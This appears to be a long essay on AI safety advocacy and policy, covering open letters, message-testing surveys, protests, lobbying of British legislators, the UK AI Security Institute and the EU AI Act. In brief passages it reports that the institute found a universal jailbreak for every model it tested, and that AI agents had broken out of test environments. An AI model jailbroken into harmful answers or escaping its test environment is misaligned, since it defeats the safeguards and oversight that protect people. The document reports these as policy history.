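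Some advocates had by then given up on working from within the frontier companies, although effective altruist leaders had been helping those companies recruit safety-focused workers a decade earlier. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, pointed readers to an appeal from Yoshua Bengio urging AI workers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

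## Open letters and appeals to the public

Yoshua Bengio signed all three of the best-known public appeals about advanced AI. In March 2023 he and thousands of others asked companies to pause training stronger models for six months. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which requested no specific action. In October 2025 he joined a call to prohibit superintelligence. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed only the May 2023 statement.

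### Three appeals

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in the month that OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), Semafor's article on a later appeal by the institute. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the pause letter, and it had no model that a pause would have affected.

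Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Eight days later the British government announced the summit it later held at Bletchley Park, although officials had probably begun planning it earlier.

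The public reacted much less. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both appeals. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities among the initial signatories. The institute later listed 134,015 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest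 group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice.

They did not all read the text the same way. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but only a requirement for adequate safety measures, although the text demands a "prohibition". The organisers did not define when training a stronger model becomes developing superintelligence, so any company could say it had not reached that point. No government has adopted the prohibition. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that stopping unilaterally would give China an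 enormous advantage, and pointed out that the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a path to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion.

### Why company heads could sign and carry on

Companies could sign the May 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI without falling behind, because their rivals signed too and nobody had to change anything. A company that paused development could have lost its position relative to competitors. The threshold in the March 2023 pause letter would have affected OpenAI most, since it had just built the strongest model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

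Roussel and colleagues use game theory to show when pausing is in a competitor's own interest. In their model, two states trying to build superintelligence each choose either to race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Losing control harms both states no matter which one caused it. Each state does best to pause, whatever the other does, if that harm is large enough relative to the value of winning safely, and does best to race if the harm is small. For some values in between, both would rather pause together than race together, but neither will pause unless it trusts the other to do the same. Racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level and the winner takes everything.

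The model describes states, but it also fits company heads. Someone in the middle range can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still keep training models as long as rivals do. In 2023 critics offered the less flattering explanation that warnings of extinction advertised the power of the companies' products and got company heads a hearing in government. The signatures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because signing required little of them either way. The signatories' actions when legislators proposed binding rules are better evidence.

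Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a moratorium at present, but they believe one is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as very harmful. Much of their evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, and two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the letters. However, a president may consider losing control far less harmful than a scientist or a voter does.

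### Why advocates kept away from the public

For years most advocates did not want a mass audience. They feared that talk of superintelligence would start the race they hoped to prevent, and the founding of OpenAI after Nick Bostrom's bestseller supported this fear. According to Transformer, they also worried that popular complaints about AI would keep extinction risk out of any legislation. Some still doubt that people without a technical background can contribute much to the discussion.

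Donors also preferred persuading elites to appealing to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over about ten years, rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to convince elite institutions that the danger was real. The money paid to train people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. But the movement gained no public following, and its insularity made others suspicious. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

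### The book and the protests

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long treated public persuasion as a distraction, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 and promoted it on a book tour. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than design them, so nobody can choose what goals a system will end up with. They also argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They want governments to halt development by international agreement.

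The book sold well, but few readers joined street protests. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay in favour of building coalitions, reports that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to the march on Washington named after the book. The essay criticises this as fewer people than work in AI safety.

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the protest group PauseAI in 2023, and in September 2025 other activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the British branch's protests has doubled about every seven months, at a total cost of around £100,000 a year. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 to 10,000 in about three years, though small groups often grow quickly at first. In June 2026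 PauseAI appealed for money in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, and a reader asked how it would tell its volunteers that its funds would run out in October.

A participant in PauseAI's 2026 lobbying and protest event came away more optimistic. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* recommends sending a technical expert and a policy expert to meetings together. It also concedes that the protest did more to build solidarity within the group than to attract outside attention.

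Some of the anger was beyond the organisers' control. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack, but Transformer found strangers on social media cheering it. The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired John Sherman, a television producer, to engage the public. It parted with him after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

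### Which messages move people

Researchers have begun to test what would get more people involved. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults and described it in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to 11 arguments about the harms of AI, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction, then measured how willing they were to act.

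*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to the field, gives some of the scores on the trial's index. Environmental harm came first with 100 and extinction last with 14, while job losses scored 58 and damage to relationships 38. The scores rank the arguments against each other and don't measure the share of readers who were ready to act, so the gap in actual willingness could be much smaller than the gap in scores.

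More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show which argument led people to sign. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. However, the researchers randomised arguments but not emotions, so the link may exist because people already inclined to protest were quicker to anger.

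*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's grant proposal on Manifund, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's funders. The fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. Preregistration makes it harder to bend the analysis towards a convenient result, but the researchers still had to choose how to word each argument.

Messages about existential risk also did poorly in an American test. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025 using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Forcing a choice prevents people from giving every message a high rating, a common problem with rating scales. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction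 did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk did comparatively well among people aged 18 to 24, but still ranked only fourth of the six themes.

Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind environmental damage in the British one, partly because the American list had no environmental message. The American focus groups suggest another reason. People cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, and felt it was up to them to retrain.

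Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the extinction message is weak because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. This is plausible, but their survey did not test any of it, and nuclear war is a counterexample. The 1983 television film *The Day After* showed an American city destroyed and still stirred the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that everyone had seen photographs of Hiroshima and that millions of viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that explains the difference, the obstacle is that nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover, which better wording can only partly overcome.

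The founder's essay finds the same pattern in behaviour. While PauseAI was gathering 300 people in London, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and the Statement on Superintelligence has over 70 times as many signatures as the Pennsylvania petition. A fairer explanation for the difference is that the residents had a local official who could reject the project, while the Statement's signatories were addressing nobody in particular.

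In experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about extinction from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about the harms AI is already causing. This contradicts critics in AI ethics, who have long said that such warnings distract people from those harms.

### Worry and votes

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated. In October 2025 Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since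 someone can oppose unregulated development and still support a race to superintelligence.

People give AI much less importance when they have to weigh it against other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group two of whose staff co-wrote the American message test, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, without prompting, the three likeliest causes of human extinction within a century. Climate change appeared in 58% of answers, nuclear weapons in 42%, and AI in 9%, about as often as natural disasters. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies in the United States and China, found that people do want society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median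 American put the risk of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be higher before preventing it became the top priority.

It is less clear whether fear of losing control of AI is rising or falling. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls, including Seismic's, as evidence that it has held steady at around 60%. According to the founder's essay, Seismic found that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Differences in the questions may explain the gap, but neither figure is good evidence of a trend without repeated polls that ask the same question.

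Voters have much clearer views on data centres. In 2026 Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Only 53% opposed having a nuclear power plant there. Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed data centres, mostly because of water, energy, noise and pollution, and because nobody had consulted them.

Worry about AI also seems to be affecting party politics in Britain. *UK AI Compass*, a survey of 2,911 adults in June 2026, found that voters leaving the governing Labour Party were the most worried about AI. Those who had given up on the system leaned towards Reform, on the right, while those who thought someone could still fix it leaned towards the Greens. But people who are unhappy about AI may be unhappy about many other things, so the survey cannot show that these voters left Labour because of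 AI. Exit polls, such as those from the American midterms, come closer to measuring AI's effect on votes.

### Whether to begin with extinction

Advocates have drawn opposite lessons from this evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares state the danger as bluntly as they can because they want development to stop, and only the danger of extinction justifies that. Message tests don't address this reason. Someone who objects to a data centre's water use will be satisfied once it uses less. That is roughly what happened in Uruguay, where Google got a project through after agreeing to make it smaller and cool it without water.

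The blunt message has also worked on some audiences. ControlAI, with a team of three, used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. A legislator in a private meeting hears the whole argument, while a survey respondent sees only one sentence. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, still thinks there is a "massive awareness gap" among the public, and his group now pays for videos by popular online creators.

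Sherman, who also fears extinction above all, would "take side roads to get to the destination". He wants advocates to seek out people who are worried about their children or a data centre behind the local school. Alex McCoy of Humans First calls these concerns symptoms of a deeper problem, how much power a few unaccountable billionaires hold. On this view, advocates would have to share control with unions, parents' groups and environmentalists, and accept that extinction might not be the top priority.

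Advocates of this approach often cite a British precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell took her own life, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram had shown her. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers many platforms and kinds of content. In an essay, the founder hopes that AI laws will expand in the same way, because testing, incident reporting and independent oversight would also help with frontier risks. However, a rule that keeps children away from companion chatbots would not slow a training run, and the founder describes the overlap as the least proven claim in the essay.

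Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would do harm even if it grew. The right policies change as the technology does, and experts can change their demands quickly, but a movement's supporters would feel betrayed by a new demand. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be campaigning for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Leicht therefore expects more popular causes, such as hostility to big corporations, to take over the movement.

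Leicht also worries that donor-funded organising could discredit the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a federal block on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so partly because the opposition looked genuine. If donors had visibly organised it, the industry could have dismissed it as fake. That argument applies best to a movement that AI safety donors create from nothing, but by mid-2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres, most of them independently of the AI safety movement. Leicht would instead back narrow groups with real constituencies, such as the youth organisation Encode. This is fairly close to what Sherman wants, except that Leicht would keep the groups separate rather than merge them into one cause.

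Both camps worry about partisanship. If one party adopts AI safety, the other may turn against it, as happened with climate change in America. The public has not split that way so far, and a statement that both Bannon and Rice could sign shows that the subject can still win support from both parties. But the language that mobilises people most may not win the same broad support. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to describe concrete harms to marginalised communities, so that people see AI regulation as a matter of social justice. That language is likely to appeal more to the left than to Bannon's followers.

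The message tests cannot settle this dispute because they measure only whether an argument makes people willing to act. Nobody has yet followed the people who join a campaign over water, jobs or children to find out how many later support limits on superintelligence.

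## The United Kingdom's summit and institute, and the European Union's AI Act

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that put growth ahead of the risks of AI. Ten weeks later Sunak announced the first international summit on AI safety. British advocates had no mass movement behind them, and the warnings that reached Sunak came from scientists, investors and company heads. The European Union spent almost three years negotiating a broad law on AI, which now puts binding duties on the companies that build frontier models. Britain has a respected testing institute but no comparable law.

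### How concern reached Rishi Sunak

British inquiries had long treated catastrophic risk as a distraction. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature", as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 2023 white paper took a similar view and left existing regulators to oversee how people used AI. Ministers thought it premature to regulate large language models directly.

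Then several warnings came close together. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, signed the pause letter and wrote an essay in the *Financial Times* against the race to build "God-like AI". Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who signed the extinction statement that month, met Sunak. They discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In June Sunak announced one, saying he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

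Sunak also chose Hogarth to lead a £100 million taskforce. The government had created it that spring largely to give Britain AI capabilities of its own, but under Hogarth it turned to safety and took on Yoshua Bengio as an adviser.

A summit suited Sunak because he had many contacts in Silicon Valley, and the United Kingdom had a stagnant economy and was looking for an international role after leaving the European Union. He could call a summit without asking Parliament, and it put no burden on the companies. Because the company heads had asked for it themselves, it is hard to say how much credit the advocates deserve. Sunak did not take up the pause letter's main request, and he left the white paper's policy on regulation in place.

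### Bletchley Park

In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak said that only the companies were testing frontier models and that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". But he said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without it. China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. For the first time, all the leading AI powers had jointly acknowledged the risks of frontier AI.

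Governments and companies also agreed to work together on testing models. According to Tech Monitor, the companies made a non-binding agreement to let partner governments evaluate their models before release. Bengio would lead an international scientific report on the risks, and more summits would follow.

More than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and other organisations had written to Sunak to call the summit a missed opportunity, because it gave little room to workers or to harms already happening. Critics of Asilomar had made a similar complaint. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" for telling the public about threats to its way of life and then declining to legislate.

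### What the institute can test and what it cannot compel

At the time of the summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Its £100 million in funding was far more than its American and European counterparts had. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

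The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, lists its main research areas in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025): hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence over people. Its staff test safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer almost any harmful question. They found one for every system they tested, but for biological misuse the search took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

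The institute's work has changed some of what companies do. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, and that some had led to fixes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that this one moved as fast as a start-up.

The institute is legally weak because no statute created it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, explains that the institute cannot make a company disclose information, change a model before release, or hold back a model the institute considers unsafe. The study also notes that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public if a company refuses access before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet given the institute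 such access, although several did later.

Voluntary access also gives the companies some power over the institute, which could lose access to the next model if it publishes harsh findings. Even with full access, testers cannot prove that a model is unable to do something dangerous; they can only show when it is able to.

### From safety to security

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

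PauseAI UK (2026) later coordinated a letter in which more than 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking these commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments, and no authority had the power to decide who was right.

By the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the organisers had replaced "safety" in the title with "action". The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. China signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the "AI Impact Summit".

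Days after the Paris meeting, Kyle, by then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may have wanted to match the language of the new Trump administration, but they think the institute kept its basic objectives. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in the institute's mandate in 15 months, towards narrower national security concerns.

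Both accounts are partly right. The government said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, so people worried about discrimination lost the most. The institute continued to work on the risk of losing control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. But a minister can change or shrink the institute's remit with an announcement.

### The law that Labour promised

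Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to Tech Monitor, Kyle said later that year that a bill would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of his department.

No such bill appeared. In January 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed in December 2025 that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, did not include one either (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). When an MP complained a week later that voluntary commitments were insufficient,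 a minister pointed to existing rules on the uses of AI, new powers over chatbots and the institute's work (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Ritchie and colleagues think ministers may have feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Labour had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7 and could not easily raise taxes or borrow more to improve public services, so it placed great hopes in AI. Kyle said he was dealing with companies that outspent the British state on innovation, and that this called for "humility" and "statecraft".

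The fear had some basis, because companies can leave the British market more easily than the much larger European one. But most of the economic gain from AI probably comes from using it rather than developing it. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that modest requirements for a few developers need not slow Britain's growth much, particularly if the requirements resemble what those companies already do.

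### Seventy briefings

While ministers were putting off the bill, ControlAI, the campaign group behind *Cold War to Code War*, began visiting ordinary legislators. Its campaign is a rough natural experiment on why politicians had failed to act. A briefing should have changed many minds if nobody had ever presented them with the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, but few if they had already considered and rejected it.

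In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the first round of briefings, from late 2024 to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the politicians were members of the House of Commons, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At first García Martínez looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. Emailing strangers worked better than expected, as long as García Martínez kept following up. Nobody was angry about the reminders, and some people were grateful. At the end of each meeting, García Martínez tried to ask who else might be interested.

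Between 80% and 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech. One staff member thought it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Several politicians said that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and they were glad to hear from someone about the risks.

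García Martínez found that opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction was a mistake, because politicians would ask how, and a young campaigner had little authority to answer. Handing over the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the list of signatories worked better. When some replied that company heads were merely promoting their products, García Martínez pointed to Hinton and Bengio, and to employees who had risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One politician was confident that if a company built something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had tried only to replace the chief executive, but he was back within five days and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

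About one in three of the legislators ControlAI briefed signed a public statement that acknowledged the extinction risk and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced AI. People had told the group at the start that no legislator would sign anything so strongly worded. The rate later rose to about one in two, according to ControlAI (2026), and by January 2026 the campaign had more than 110 British supporters. The group also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords.

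These figures come from ControlAI itself, which intended them partly for donors. The politicians were not a random sample, since those who weren't interested could ignore the emails, and introductions from supporters probably brought in people more likely to agree. The 110 supporters make up about 6% of the roughly 1,750 members of Britain's legislatures. Signing was also a small commitment, because it bound nobody to a vote, and Labour members who called for binding rules on the most powerful AI were repeating their own manifesto.

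Even so, the result counts against the view that advocates failed because their case was weak. Most of these politicians had never heard that case, and a 45-minute meeting persuaded many of them to endorse it publicly. The movement could have afforded such meetings for most of the previous decade but did not hold them. The meetings also show the limits of persuading legislators when the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable.

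ControlAI has since used its method abroad. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and the number of briefings its staff had given in Canada and Germany had risen from about 50 to more than 100 within two months. ControlAI's page on its American work reports over 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. Because that total combines members with staff, it measures only access.

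### Britain's cyber bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* pointed out that such bills from individual members very rarely become law. The government refused to support Sobel's bill, saying it was not the "right approach", but remained open to narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

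In August, Narayan still defended voluntary testing but would not rule out making it compulsory (eWEEK, 2026, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). By early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Members of the House of Lords went further and called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). According to Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*), the government struggled to agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover.

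On 12 October the government said it would consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and deals mainly with essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists "loss of control", in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, among the risks. Narayan told companies "do not release" a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no legal power to enforce this.

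A week later ministers proposed an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it aims to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warning that a developer based anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, order tests and punish a refusal. Smith also objected that the government had left Parliament almost no time to examine the amendment.

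Even on Smith's reading, these powers would apply to a developer because of who uses its model, whereas Labour had promised rules for all the most powerful models. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, lists ten gaps, including no legal right to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. Britain therefore still had no frontier AI law at the start of December 2026, three years after the Bletchley summit.

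ControlAI may deserve some credit for the turn towards legislation. Early in 2026, one of its supporters proposed an amendment on superintelligence to the same cyber bill, months before ministers proposed theirs. But Narayan justified the new measures by saying that AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. He also acted soon after agents had broken out of their test environments, and such visible incidents explain the timing better than the briefings do.

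### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing. A general-purpose model, which can both write code and assess job applicants, has no single use, so its developer would have escaped most of the duties.

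The Future of Life Institute began lobbying in Brussels that year to close this gap. It argued that every product built on a flawed model would inherit the flaw, and that small companies buying access to the model could not fix it. The Future Society, a think tank that also works on AI risk, pressed for similar rules. The member states added general-purpose systems to their version of the law during 2022 and adopted it that December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The advocates had helped put the subject on the agenda before the public noticed it.

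After ChatGPT's release, many more people saw that the draft AI Act had a gap in its coverage of general-purpose AI. In April 2023, more than fifty researchers and organisations, many of them critics of talk about extinction, warned the EU not to exempt such systems. They worried about discrimination, errors and corporate power, and wanted developers held accountable for them. These critics and AI safety advocates had often dismissed each other, but both were asking the EU to regulate general-purpose AI. In June, the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers.

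Companies had far better access to officials than civil society groups did. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, seven times as many as civil society's 12, and academic researchers had one. The count doesn't show what anyone said in the meetings or whether it persuaded the officials.

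Some AI company leaders lobbied to weaken rules they supported in public. *TIME* reported that OpenAI had privately asked EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In May 2023 he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, then withdrew the threat within days. He may have signed the extinction statement sincerely and may have thought these particular rules were bad, but he was much more willing to sign a warning than to accept legal obligations.

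### The opposition of France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, when negotiations were almost over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the developers of these models. They proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, helped Mistral. The companies argued that regulation would leave Europe dependent on American models, which was a European form of the race argument.

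Parliament's negotiators refused to give up the rules, and some European businesses supported them. An association of small technology companies preferred duties on developers, since its members would otherwise be responsible for models they had not built. After about three days of talks, negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. All developers would have light duties, only those with the largest models would have heavy ones, and a code of practice would set out the details. Two months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's independent champion.

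The heavy duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ritchie and colleagues note that only a handful of models exceeded this threshold when negotiators discussed it.

The AI Act's computing threshold helps to explain why safety advocates did well in Brussels. Researchers close to the movement had spent 2023 arguing that governments should regulate only the most capable models, and that computing power was a practical way to identify them. This gave legislators a threshold that developers could check before training began and that nearly every European company fell below. Regulators could also require developers to test whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons. The Statement on Superintelligence set no comparable standard for regulators to enforce.

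The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure, but it may not reflect how dangerous the model is. Companies can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer when it answers, and the training total does not include that computation. The law can also cover models that are no longer near the frontier, since by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above the threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold and can designate smaller models if they are dangerous enough.

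### The duties and the code of practice

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. Every developer must document how it built its model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

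From August 2026 the Act also gave the Commission's AI Office powers to enforce these duties, and Britain's institute has no such powers. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, have it taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted the code of practice with comments from nearly a thousand participants. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers got their own workshops with the drafters, while civil society had much less opportunity to take part. The code appeared in July 2025, two months late. Signing it is voluntary, but for developers who sign, following the code is the simplest way to show that they comply with the law.

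The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control had been the advocates' central worry since MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, and it was now named in a document that regulators would use to judge compliance with a binding law. Earlier drafts had given more weight to discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights, and the change disappointed the groups that cared most about them.

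OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it, saying that Europe was on the wrong path. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does.

### Delays in 2025 and 2026

By the time the duties began, European politicians were more worried about falling behind than about the dangers of AI. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. In July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act, but a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause.

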